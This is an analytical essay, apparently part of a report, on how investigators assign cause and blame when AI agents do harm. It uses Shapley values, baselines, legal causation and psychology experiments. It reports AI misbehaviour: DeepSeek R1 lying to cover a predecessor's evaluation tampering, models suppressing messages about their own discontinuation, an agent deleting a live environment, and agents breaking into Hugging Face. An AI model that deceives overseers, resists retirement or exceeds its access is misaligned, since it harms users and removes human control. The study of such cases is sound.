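The choice of baseline therefore affects both the amount of blame and its division. In the refund case, suppose the harm rate with an ordinary note is 0.02 if the prompt says "carefully" and 0.04 if it says "politely". Combining these with the earlier figures gives two different divisions between the note and the word "quickly":

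| Replacement for "quickly" | Note's share | Share of "quickly" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "carefully" | 0.305 | 0.275 | 0.58 |
| "politely" | 0.475 | 0.085 | 0.56 |

The note and the word look almost equally to blame when the baseline is "carefully", but the note gets more than five times as much blame as the word when the baseline is "politely".

Shares can also hide how the inputs combine. In the invoice case, where either false approval was enough for the payment, each gets a share of 1/2. The password and the instruction get the same shares, although there both were necessary. An operator who sees only "half each" can't tell whether correcting one input would have prevented the harm. (The degree of responsibility does distinguish the two cases.)

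Each input's share of the blame also depends on how the investigator divides the context. If the instruction consists of two sentences, both necessary, and the investigator counts them separately, each of the three inputs gets 1/3. Whoever wrote the instruction then gets 2/3 of the blame instead of 1/2, even though the text is the same.

### Why a theorem doesn't settle the baseline

Researchers often justify Shapley values by citing a theorem that no other method of division has four desirable properties. The shares must add up to the total, an input that never makes a difference must get nothing, and inputs that play identical roles must get equal shares. The fourth property, linearity, requires that if we add two results together, each input's share of the sum equals the sum of its shares of the two results.

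*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) argues that this theorem doesn't establish a unique way to explain a model. The theorem requires a value for every set of inputs, but a model doesn't come with such values. To get them, researchers have to decide what the model receives when an input is absent, and they have done so in many ways that give very different results.

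In one of their examples, a model's output is y², and the data also contain a variable x that the model never uses. In the case to be explained, x and y are both 5, and no other case has x = 5 or y = 5. One popular version of the method treats absent variables as unknown and averages the output over cases that match the known values. Knowing that x = 5 is enough to identify this case, so x gets the same share as y, 11.25, even though it has no influence on the model. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a model that predicts the progress of diabetes, where all seven of the ten variables that the model ignored got non-zero shares.

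They recommend replacing each absent variable with its value in one fixed baseline, and prove a uniqueness result for this version. Variables that the model ignores now receive no blame. An investigator who edits an agent's context makes much the same kind of replacement, so the result is somewhat reassuring, but it assumes the baseline has already been chosen.

Chen and colleagues show how arbitrary a fixed baseline can be. They take a simple model that uses a person's height, weight and gender, and set the baseline for each to zero. A man's gender gets a share of 0 if the data record men as 0, but −10 if they record men as 1, even though the model's prediction for him is the same.

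*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey, extends the point to other methods of scoring inputs. It classifies the methods by five choices:

- the value function, which defines what it means for an input to be absent;
- the reference, with which the method compares the actual input;
- the path, along which some methods move gradually from the reference to the actual input;
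- the perturbation distribution, which determines what counts as a small change to the input;
- the conservation rule, by which some methods pass credit backwards through a model's internal layers.

Someone who edits text and re-runs an agent mainly has to make the first two choices. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for researchers to report them. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means full agreement).

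Reporting the assumptions may not stop people from trusting the numbers too much. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, review cases using a model's risk score. For some reviews they also saw one of eight versions of Shapley values, and for others they saw no explanation. Over 3,735 reviews, no version reliably improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of greater confidence by roughly half. The cases were rows of data rather than text, so the effect may differ for reports about agents. Still, a manager who reads that an input was "47.5% to blame" could easily mistake the figure for a measurement.

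### A test with a known answer

Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, uses Shapley values to divide blame among an agent's steps. A step is "present" if the tool keeps the action the agent took, and "absent" if the agent decides again. The baseline is therefore what the agent usually does at that point.

To check the method, Shah simulated a process that ends badly only if two particular steps both go wrong. The correct total was 1 − q² = 0.91, so each step goes wrong with probability q = 0.30 when the simulation redraws it. We can work out the correct shares from this:

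| Steps kept as they were | Chance of a bad outcome |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| One | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Keeping a step adds 0.21 to the chance of a bad outcome if the other step is redrawn and 0.70 if the other step is also kept, an average of 0.455. The tool estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for an irrelevant third step, with a total of 0.909.

Testing the steps one at a time would not have given a usable division. The two effects add up to 1.40, well over the true total, if the tool keeps the other step as it was during each test, and to only 0.42 if it redraws that step.

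This is good evidence that the tool calculates Shapley values correctly, at least in a simple simulation, but it can't show that they are the right way to divide blame. For instance, an agent that always went wrong at both steps would have q = 1 and a total of zero, so the method would assign no blame even though no agent could be less reliable.

The calculation also needs many runs when there are many inputs. Three inputs have 8 combinations of actual and baseline texts, but ten have 1,024, which would take more than 30,000 runs at 30 runs each. Shah's tool therefore samples orders of arrival at random and pairs each with its reverse. It makes fresh runs whenever a combination comes up again, because reusing old results would make the shares look more certain than they are.

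### The input or the model?

So far the model has stayed the same, but an investigator can change that too, for example with Shah's *do_policy*. Suppose an incident involved model A and some hazard in its context, such as the false order note, and that the investigator also tests model B:

| | With the hazard | Without the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.05 |

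Removing the hazard while keeping model A lowers the harm rate by 0.55, which suggests that the hazard is to blame. Switching to model B while keeping the hazard lowers the harm rate by the same amount, which suggests that model A is to blame. Model A's developer will prefer the first comparison, and whoever wrote the false note will prefer the second.

If the baseline is model B without the hazard, the Shapley value assigns 0.275 each to model A and the hazard. But the investigator could choose a different baseline model. Suppose most shops use model C, which has a harm rate of 0.58 with the hazard. Compared with model C, model A contributes only 0.02. The investigator could also use model A's previous version or the safest model on the market. The investigator can't delete the model, because there would be no agent without one.

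### Lewontin's objection

The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that a single event can't, even in principle, be divided into quantitative shares among causes that interact. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin 2006, a reprint of a 1974 article), he gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one man mixes mortar for the other, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick doesn't tell us who contributed more. In the same way, we can't say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

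The grid of models A and B is an example of this. We might attribute 0.05 of the 0.60 to neither the hazard nor the model. The other 0.55 requires both, so it is due no more to one than to the other.

Scientists often respond by studying variation instead, asking how much of the difference between individuals goes with differences in genes and how much with differences in environment. Lewontin objects that this answers a different question, and that the answer depends on the population. Both objections also apply to agents. The table below divides the variation in harm rates across a group of shops, assuming that the hazard is equally common with either model.

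| Runs on model A | Runs with the hazard | Variation due to the hazard | Due to the model | Due only to the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 89% | 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10% | 90% | 1% | 89% | 10% |

Every row has the same four harm rates, and each model responds to the hazard in the same way. Only the mix of models and hazards differs, yet the hazard accounts for nearly all the variation in one group of shops and almost none in another.

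Lewontin also warns that removing one source of variation doesn't necessarily reduce the total. In the middle row, moving every shop to model A would increase the variation by a third, because more shops would respond to the hazard. Moving them all to model B would eliminate the variation. An operator could foresee either result from the original grid, but neither from a percentage for "the model". Geneticists call the equivalent grid for genes and environments a norm of reaction, and Lewontin considers it the real object of study.

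One can accept all this and still want to divide the blame. The mortar-mixer and the bricklayer have to split their pay, and they can agree on a fair rule without pretending to measure how much of the wall each one built. The Shapley value suits this purpose, since economists have long used it to divide shared costs. If a model's developer and a shop's operator must jointly compensate a customer, paying half each may be a reasonable rule for them to adopt, though it would not be a fact about the agent.

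Such a rule can involve less obvious choices than equal shares. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) simulate a clinician and an AI assistant who treat a patient for sepsis and fail. They estimate that the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the assistant at one step. They attribute 54.4% of this improvement to changes in the patient's condition and 45.6% to how the clinician and the assistant would have acted afterwards. They then use Shapley values to divide the 45.6% between the clinician and the assistant.

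But their formula counts the later decisions first and assigns the rest to the patient's condition, including any improvement that needed both. The percentages are reported to decimal places, but counting the condition first could give different ones.

Lewontin's advice to report the harm rate for every combination tested seems right for most investigations. Shares of blame are worth adding only when someone has to divide a cost.

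### Kelley's covariation test

People face the same choice between input and model when they explain one another's behaviour. If a diner sends back a bowl of soup, we may blame the soup or decide that the diner is fussy. In 1967, the social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people decide by asking three questions, which also work for agents:

| Question | Answer that points to the input | Answer that points to the model |
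|---|---|---|
| Do other agents do it in the same situation? | Yes | No |
| Does this agent do it in other situations? | No | Yes |
| Does it repeat? | Yes | Yes |

If the behaviour doesn't repeat, Kelley's theory points to passing circumstances. For an agent, a rare harmful action may result from the random choice of tokens.

We run other models in the same context to find out whether they show the same behaviour, and run the same model in other contexts to find out whether the behaviour occurs there too. Re-running the agent without any change shows whether the behaviour repeats.

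Model B doesn't do the harm in the same situation, which points to model A as the cause, but model A rarely does it without the hazard, which points to the hazard. Kelley's theory attributes the behaviour in such cases to the combination of the two, as when a diner who rarely complains dislikes a soup that everyone else enjoys. This describes the grid better than blaming the hazard or the model alone.

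### The evaluation-tampering experiment

Real models can produce the same mixture. In Aditya and Gerson's experiment, DeepSeek R1 read a note about tampering with a test. When questioned, it lied in 46.9% of runs if an earlier copy of itself had written the note, but in only 7.4% if an employee had. The note's writer explained the tampering as a way to prevent an accurate assessment of the models for use in autonomous weapons.

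Changing the note's author changed R1's rate more than sixfold, but it changed the rates of other models that read the same two notes at most twofold. By Kelley's first question, the strong response to the author is therefore attributable to R1, but lying about the note is not.

Answering the second question shows how much the note's content mattered. When the earlier copy had tampered with the test for fun, R1 hid this in only 1 of 86 runs, which also shows that R1 understood the question it was asked to cover the note. When the reasons were more serious, such as preventing surveillance or the model's retirement, R1 again lied more often for its earlier self than for an employee. So R1 wasn't deceptive in general, and its loyalty to its earlier self depended on the reason for the tampering.

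Even R1's tendency to lie for an earlier copy depended partly on the note's wording. The original note ended with a sentence expressing hope that the reader would understand. Removing that sentence, or replacing it with an invitation for R1 to make its own decision, greatly reduced R1's deception. With the invitation, all the models lied less for an earlier copy, but they lied for the employee about as often as before.

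The best explanation is both that R1 has an unusual tendency to act consistently with its earlier self and that this note brought it out. That is a reasonable conclusion about R1, but not a rule for other models. DeepSeek V3.2 tended to lie more for the employee, and which author it favoured varied with the reason for tampering. Aditya and Gerson would have little confidence in predicting V3.2's behaviour for a new combination of author and reason.

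The contrast between sixfold and twofold also depends on how we measure change. Statisticians often use odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. R1's odds of deception fell from 0.88 to 0.08, a factor of about 11. If another model's rate fell from 90% to 45%, the rate would only halve, but the odds would also fall by a factor of 11. An investigator who wants to say how unusual R1 is should therefore report each model's starting rate as well as the ratio.

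### Many models and many inputs

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, studied inputs and models together on a much larger scale. Working mostly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, they collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated environments. The newest models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were from late 2025. Each environment gave the model a chance to do something people would disapprove of, which the researchers call unsanctioned behaviour. For example, an assistant sorting messages for a chief executive could suppress one that recommended discontinuing the assistant.

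They varied 12 features of each environment, with a few exceptions. Six were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an AI pursuing goals of its own:

- whether the system prompt gave it a goal;
- whether its goals conflicted with those of humans;
- whether it faced a threat such as replacement;
- whether people would review its actions;
- whether misbehaving would achieve anything;
- whether its reasoning was private.

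The six non-strategic features included the date, irrelevant filler text, and instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour or to act independently.

Järviniemi and colleagues chose the value of each feature at random, independently of the others. This lets them separate the features' effects without testing every combination. They then fitted the formula

odds of unsanctioned behaviour = exp(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂))

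where F₁ to F₁₂ are the features, each c gives the effect of one feature, and b reflects how readily a particular model misbehaves in a particular environment.

Instructions to pursue a goal, conflicts between goals, instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, and instructions about independence had the largest effects. In 92% of the cases where goal instructions or goal conflicts clearly affected a model, they increased unsanctioned behaviour, as expected. This consistency is good evidence that models in general respond to these inputs. By contrast, filler text tended to increase unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models and reduce it in Meta's, and made almost no difference to Google's. An investigator who tested only one company's models could therefore blame or clear the filler text depending on which company they chose.

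To compare the two groups of features, they measured how much better the formula predicted behaviour with the strategic features alone (A′), the non-strategic features alone (B′), and all of them (C′) than with none. The strategic share is

(A′ − B′ + C′) / 2C′

This is a Shapley value, expressed as a fraction of the total. The strategic group contributes A′ if it is added first and C′ − B′ if it is added second, and the formula averages the two. Across the 17 models with enough data, the strategic share was slightly over half, and for most models it was between 30% and 70%. It showed no clear trend as models became more capable.

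Lewontin's objection applies to this share, which depends on how the researchers wrote each feature. They often described threats and conflicts over several paragraphs, but hinted more subtly at whether misbehaving would work. A blunter hint might have had a larger effect and raised the strategic share. Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear what to infer from a share of about half.

More capable models seemed more sensitive to conflicts between goals, though they varied widely. The effect was especially large for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, most of all in an environment where a user asked for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. These models almost never disobeyed unless goals conflicted. When they did disobey, they often just asked the user to clarify, which is much less worrying than the label "unsanctioned" makes it sound.

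Pooling the results can also hide differences between models. When Järviniemi and colleagues combine several models, the formula gives each one its own starting point b but assumes that a feature has the same effect on all of them. The hazard multiplies model A's odds of harm by 28.5 and leaves model B's unchanged, so combining the two would produce a moderate effect that describes neither. Their separate results for individual models avoid this problem.

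The environments were not typical of ordinary use. The models hardly ever misbehaved at first, so the researchers adjusted the environments until the models did. They tested each adjustment on randomly chosen models and features to avoid exaggerating the effect of any one model or threat. This makes comparisons within the study fairer, but the models may behave differently in ordinary use, and some of their outputs mentioned a suspicion that they were being tested.

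### The Kiro dispute

A company may have to say publicly whether its agent was to blame. In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, went down after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to The Standard, the Financial Times reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

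Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption affected only a service for tracking cloud costs in one of its 39 regions, and that the same problem could occur with any developer tool, with or without AI, or with manual action. Amazon also denied the newspaper's report of a second incident.

The two accounts are compatible as descriptions of what happened. Access settings aren't part of the text that a model reads, but we can treat them like the hazard in the grid. Amazon compares what happened with a case in which Kiro had narrower access and so could not have deleted the environment. Those who blame Kiro compare it with a case in which a competent engineer had the same access and would probably have fixed the problem without deleting anything. Both comparisons could be right, just as both the hazard and model A could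 account for the same 0.55.

Amazon's remark about other tools only weakly answers Kelley's first question, because it establishes that others *could* have caused the outage with the same access, but not how often they *would* have. Kiro contributed little if engineers and other tools often delete the environment when given the same task and access. If they almost never do, the outage required both Kiro and the settings, and "not AI" is misleading. Amazon gave no such rates, but it could estimate Kiro's by repeating the task in an isolated copy of the system, then compare it with the rates for other agents and its own engineers.

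Amazon also has an interest in the answer, because it sells Kiro by subscription. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership had set a target of 80% weekly use. The other side relies largely on unnamed employees. One told The Decoder that engineers had let the agent act "without intervention" and that the outages were "entirely foreseeable". That suggests also comparing the agent working alone with the same agent when a person checks its plan.

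After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. A reviewer could stop a harmful deletion by a person or an agent, so the rule was sensible whichever account is right. It is therefore not evidence that Kiro did not contribute to the outage.

In a later dispute about outages on its shopping site, Amazon again separated the use of AI from the cause. It said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that its systems had let a user error have a wider impact than it should have.

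The phrase "user error" implies more than either comparison does. To call the access settings misconfigured, Amazon must compare them with the settings someone should have chosen.

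## From cause to blame: what the input ought to have been

The required baseline makes that kind of comparison explicit. The investigator replaces the actual input with the one that a rule or duty called for, re-runs the agent, and calculates

effect of x = H(x) − H(r)

where H is again the harm rate and r is the required input.

Suppose the shop in the refund case had a written policy that its agent must refer refund requests above $100 to a human, but whoever wrote the system prompt left this rule out. With the rule added, the agent makes the wrong refund in 2% of runs rather than 60%, so the omission has an effect of 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58.

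| Input | What it ought to have been | Harm rate | Effect | Effect against an ordinary input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | The same message | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Order note | The same note without the false line | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| System prompt | The same prompt with the line about refunds above $100 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

The customer complained honestly and had no duty to write anything else, so the message they should have sent is the one they did send. If they had lied about the laptop, the message they should have sent would be a truthful complaint. Correcting either the note or the prompt would have prevented nearly all the wrong refunds, so neither writer can avoid blame by citing the other's mistake.

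### Usual is not the same as required

Under the typical baseline, the system prompt gets no blame because every run at this shop lacks the line. Including other shops in the baseline may not change that. Suppose 50 shops have the same policy and the same prompt, except that only three include the line. The average harm rate with their prompts is (3 × 0.02 + 47 × 0.60)/50, or about 0.57, so this shop's prompt has an effect of only 0.03, because the correct prompt is too rare to affect the average much. An input can also be unusual without breaching any duty, as when a customer complains in rhyme.

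An operator can often satisfy a duty in more than one way. If the policy had allowed any limit up to $1,000, a prompt with a $1,000 limit would have complied, and the agent could still have paid the $900 refund. The fair comparison is with the least the operator could have done to satisfy the duty, because an operator who did that much would have done nothing wrong. Under that policy, the breach would have made no difference to the refund.

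Comparing with the required baseline can also show that a breach had nothing to do with the harm. If the policy also required a privacy notice in the prompt, and adding the missing notice leaves the harm rate at 0.60, the operator broke a rule, but that breach did not cause the refund.

### The speeding driver

Negligence law compares careless conduct with careful conduct, not with doing nothing. Suppose a driver doing 40 mph where the limit is 30 mph hits a pedestrian who steps into the road. The car needs 36 metres to stop from 40 mph and 23 metres from 30 mph. Most drivers on this road also do 40 mph.

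| What the driver might have done | Pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead | Pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed at home | No collision | No collision |
| Driven at the usual 40 | Collision | Collision |
| Driven at the legal 30 | No collision | Collision |

Courts normally use the last row, so the speeding caused the collision at 30 metres but not at 15, though a slower impact might still have done less damage. The first row would make every driver a cause of every collision, and the second would excuse speeding wherever it was common.

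The NESS test needs the same care, because driving is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions in both columns, since there is no collision without a car. Wright therefore asked whether the wrongful aspect of the conduct was a necessary element. At 15 metres the excess speed was not necessary, because a car at the legal speed would have been enough to cause the collision.

The test is most useful when two people neglect their duties. Suppose the shop's only refund reviewer approves every refund without reading it. Adding the missing line to the prompt would have sent the refund to this reviewer, who would have approved it. A careful reviewer would not have helped either, because the agent never sent the refund for review. Each omission fails the but-for test because of the other.

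Wright considered a similar case, in which a driver never pressed the brakes, but they would not have worked anyway. He counted the failure to brake as a cause and the faulty brakes as irrelevant, since nobody had tried them. By the same reasoning, the missing line was a cause of the refund and the reviewer's carelessness was not, because no refund reached the reviewer. The shop still needs to correct both the missing line and the carelessness.

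### Abnormal conditions and voluntary acts

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré asked how lawyers and other people pick out one cause from many necessary conditions. They found that people favour abnormal conditions, which depart from the usual course of things or from what people expect of one another, and voluntary acts, which are free, deliberate and informed.

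People usually stop tracing a harm back when they reach a voluntary act. In an example from Hart and Honoré, someone drops a lit cigarette in dry bracken, and just as the flames are dying, a second person deliberately pours petrol on them and the forest burns down. They hold that the second person caused the forest fire and the first did not, although both acts were necessary for it.

Courts have sometimes extended this to acts that nobody meant to be harmful. *Causal Supersession*, by Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, discusses the American case Carter v. Towne (1870), in which a shopkeeper sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could get at it. The child was later hurt, but the court held that the sale was not the legal cause of the injury.

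If a fraudster planted the false line in the order note, the operator could argue that the fraud alone caused the refund. The argument is weak if the duty existed to guard against such acts. In the English case Stansbie v. Troman (1948), a decorator left a house unlocked and a thief walked in. The court held the decorator liable because locking a door is meant to keep thieves out. A rule that a human must approve large refunds serves much the same purpose.

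### The gardener and the Queen

If a gardener fails to water some plants and they die, people blame the gardener. But the plants would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered them, so her failure passes the but-for test too. If omissions can be causes, there seem to be far too many causes. Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016), in *Cause by Omission and Norm*, call this the problem of profligate causes, a name they take from Peter Menzies.

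A system prompt likewise lacks infinitely many lines that would have prevented the refund. A ban on all refunds would have brought the harm rate to zero, so omitting it had an effect of 0.60. That is slightly more than the effect of omitting the line the policy required, so the investigator can't use the size of the effect to decide which omission to blame.

As a solution, Sarah McGrath proposed in 2005 that an omission causes an outcome if and only if both occur and the omitted act is a "normal would-be preventer" of the outcome. Henne and colleagues defend this view. Watering the plants is the gardener's job, so the gardener's watering them is a normal preventer, but the Queen's watering them is not. Similarly, the shop's policy makes the line about large refunds a normal preventer, but a ban on refunds is not one, because nothing required the shop to impose it.

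Henne and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. In one story, a machine breaks down because neither Janet nor Kate has put oil in it. Oiling it is Janet's job. When Kate had no duty to oil it, 21% of participants agreed that her failure caused the breakdown. When Kate was Janet's backup, 92% agreed, and 95% still agreed that Janet's failure caused it. In participants' judgment, Kate's duty added a second cause without removing the first, as with the note and the prompt in the refund case.

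Some philosophers reply that omissions explain outcomes but don't cause them. But participants in another of the experiments agreed about equally that the machine broke down "because" Kate hadn't oiled it and that her failure "caused" the breakdown. An investigator can use either word, since the harm rates are the same either way.

A rival approach is to ask how stable a causal connection is. The Brains Blog's *Invariance and Causation by Absence* (2021) suggests that people who want causal knowledge they can apply elsewhere should favour causes that would work under many background conditions. Investigators can test stability by trying many false notes. The line about large refunds might stop nearly all of them, while a line forbidding the agent to believe the word "pre-approved" might stop only one. Stability is a good reason to prefer the first line as a remedy. But a ban on all refunds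 would be even more stable, so investigators need the duty as well.

### How rules affect judgements of cause

Experiments show that rules influence causal judgements even when nobody has omitted anything. In the best-known example, by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a university receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them and professors may not, but both usually do. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe 2009) reports that participants gave an average of 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7 to the statement that the professor caused the problem, and 2.8 to the statement that the assistant did.

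Both acts were necessary and both were common, so the difference seems to come from the rule. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that this way of judging is useful because people looking for a cause are often looking for something to change. It makes more sense to stop professors from breaking the rule than to stop assistants from doing what the rule allows.

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, found that the effect reverses when either act would have been enough. In one of their four stories, Billy and Suzy enter a room at the same moment and set off a motion detector. Versions of the story differed in whether the detector needed two people or only one, and in whether Billy had permission to be there. The table shows how strongly 426 participants agreed, across the four stories, that Billy caused the outcome.

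| | Billy followed the rules | Billy broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both acts needed | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| Either act enough | 4.18 | 3.25 |

Icard and colleagues had predicted this from a simple model. People imagine the situation again, sometimes with Billy's act and sometimes without it. When they leave the act out, they check whether it was necessary. When they keep it, they let the other act vary and check whether Billy's was sufficient. Let c be the probability that they imagine Billy's act and a the probability that they imagine Suzy's. The strength of Billy's act as a cause is then

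- (1 − c) + c × a, if both acts are needed;
- c, if either is enough.

People are less likely to imagine acts that break rules, so a breach lowers c. Suppose a is 0.8 and a breach lowers c from 0.8 to 0.2. The strength of Billy's act rises from 0.84 to 0.96 if both acts are needed, but falls from 0.80 to 0.20 if either is enough. The model correctly predicts the direction of both changes, but people's ratings fell much less than it predicts when either act was enough.

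This could matter in a case like the invoice, where either false approval alone was enough to trigger the payment. If one was a forgery and the other an honest mistake, people might rate the forgery as less of a cause. Few would think the forger less to blame, so a jury's sense of what caused a harm is a poor substitute for a judgement of fault.

The reversal counts against the idea that participants first decide whom to blame and then call that person the cause, since a rule-breaker should attract blame either way. Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022), in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, provide further evidence from stories with nobody to blame. In one, a machine buzzes if a red wire and a black wire both touch a battery. In this story and one about an alien's organs, participants gave a part causal ratings 1.0 to 1.6 points higher on a 7-point scale when it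 was not working as it should.

Other results suggest that blame does play a part. The Psychologist describes a 1992 experiment by Mark Alicke about a driver who has an accident while speeding home. People blamed the driver more when the driver was hurrying to hide cocaine than when the driver was hurrying to hide a present, although the motive made no difference to the crash.

Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), in *Two types of typicality*, argue that when people say a person "caused" something, they usually mean that the person was responsible for it. They varied the pen story and found that people who *regularly* took pens got higher ratings, whereas it made no difference whether other professors and assistants usually took them. An operator that always uses a faulty prompt has an effect of zero under the typical baseline, but these participants might well have considered it more of a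 cause because it always uses that prompt. The evidence is mixed, however, because Icard and colleagues repeated their own experiment with rare events in place of forbidden ones and got the same reversal.

If Sytsma and colleagues are right, a jury asked whether the operator caused the refund is partly being asked whether the operator was responsible. But the causal evidence is supposed to help the jury decide who was responsible. *Causation and the Silly Norm Effect* raises a similar worry, that ordinary words may not mean what the law takes them to mean. Harm rates avoid the problem because they don't depend on how anyone uses the word "cause".

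### When an AI chooses illegal means

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied how people judge an AI that pursues an innocent goal by illegal means. They told 50 people about an AI that is asked by a user to "generate money quickly" and decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. A second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the user had asked for. Participants rated the AI and the user separately, on a scale from 0 to 100.

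| What the user did | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for money (first study) | 80 | 42 | 78 | 45 |
| Asked for money (second study) | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| Told the AI to hack the bank | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Only mentioned needing money, and the AI chose the goal too | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Participants put most of the causal responsibility on whichever party had chosen to hack the bank, much as Hart and Honoré's account of voluntary acts would suggest. When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user 20 points higher than the AI as a cause, even though they thought the loss was about as unlikely without the user as without the AI, so they weren't simply applying the but-for test.

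Participants also held humans to a stricter standard. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human decided to hack the bank, the human's causal rating was about 92, compared with 80 for an AI that did the same. In another version, the AI's developer had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants rated the developer as highly causal and the user as less causal than before, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed.

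These results suggest that many people would say the agent caused the wrong refund, since the operator asked only for speed. But a court can't make a language model pay compensation, so someone still has to ask which people neglected a duty. The story also told participants that the AI "took the initiative", but in a real incident investigators have to find out whether it did.

People may use different baselines for humans and AIs. Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, showed 50 people simulated car journeys in which a human and an AI shared the driving and arrived late. Judgements about the human depended on whether the car would have arrived on time if the human had made the opposite choice about who should drive. For the AI, a simpler model based on how much it had actually contributed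 matched people's judgements better than the null baseline the researchers had expected them to use, which was the journey without the AI's help.

### Knowledge and control

A party that breaches a duty and causes harm may deserve little blame if it could not foresee the harm or lacked enough control to prevent it. Carro and Lagnado use Alicke's theory, which distinguishes three kinds of control. For the operator, these depend on whether it freely chose to leave out the line, how directly the omission led to the payment, and whether it wanted or expected wrong refunds. An employee who had to use a prompt written by head office would have little control of the first kind.

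Chockler and Halpern, whose degree of responsibility depends on how many other things must change before an input becomes decisive, also defined a degree of blame that takes account of knowledge:

degree of blame = Σ P(s) × (degree of responsibility in s)

The sum covers every situation s that the party thought possible before acting, and P(s) is the probability the party gave it. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. All ten marksmen have a degree of blame of 1/10, because each thought there was a one-in-ten chance of firing the fatal shot.

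Suppose the operator left out the line because it was 90% sure that the payment software would block refunds above $100 anyway. The operator's degree of responsibility would be 0 if the software did block them, since the omission would be harmless, and 1 if it did not. Its degree of blame is therefore 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. If an engineer's warning had instead made the operator 95% sure that the block was off, its degree of blame would be 0.95. The effect of the missing line is 0.58 in both cases.

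Taken literally, the formula lets operators avoid blame through ignorance, since an operator who never thinks about refunds gets a degree of blame of 0. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a fatal drug without knowing its side effects. They suggest that a court would use the probabilities the doctor *should* have had, given what doctors ought to read. Applying this approach to the operator requires a standard for what the operator should have believed.

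### Judging with hindsight

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, objects to this way of thinking in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006). Investigators who know how an accident ended can easily see what people "should have" done, but that describes events that didn't happen and doesn't explain why people's actions made sense to them at the time. Dekker adds that organisations have so many rules that investigators can nearly always find one that somebody broke.

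The objection is strong against duties that investigators invent afterwards. Suppose an investigator says the system prompt should have told the agent to distrust any order note containing the word "pre-approved". Adding that line might also lower the harm rate to 0.02, which would give its absence an effect of 0.58, the same as for the line in the policy. The investigator can't distinguish the two by re-running the agent. But the shop had its policy before the refund, and nobody had reason to think of the other line until they saw the false note.

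A duty can support blame only if the party could have known about it beforehand. A dated policy, contract or law is the best evidence of that. When nothing is in writing, American courts sometimes use Judge Learned Hand's 1947 test, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose the shop handled 200 refunds above $100 each month and a human check cost $2 per refund, or $400 a month. If the shop could have predicted that 1% of these refunds would be wrong, at an average loss of $300, the expected monthly loss was 200 × 0.01 × $300 = $600, and the check was required. If the best prediction was 0.5%, the expected loss was $300 and the check wasn't required.

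An investigator who has just read about a wrong refund of $900 will tend to overestimate the probability. They can counter this by estimating it from records that predate the incident, or by asking someone who doesn't know how the case ended. Listing the relevant duties before running any tests also makes it harder to search the rulebook for a convenient breach.

Dekker's objection still applies when the duty is genuine, because knowing that the operator should have included the line doesn't explain why it was missing. Perhaps the prompt had to stay under a length limit, or the person who wrote it had never seen the refund policy. If the shop blames that person and looks no further, the next person to write a prompt may leave out the same line.

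## The 2026 Hugging Face attack under different baselines

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. People have since blamed the agents' tasks, their prompts, the messages they sent each other, their training and OpenAI's safeguards. Blaming each of these means comparing the attack with a different alternative.

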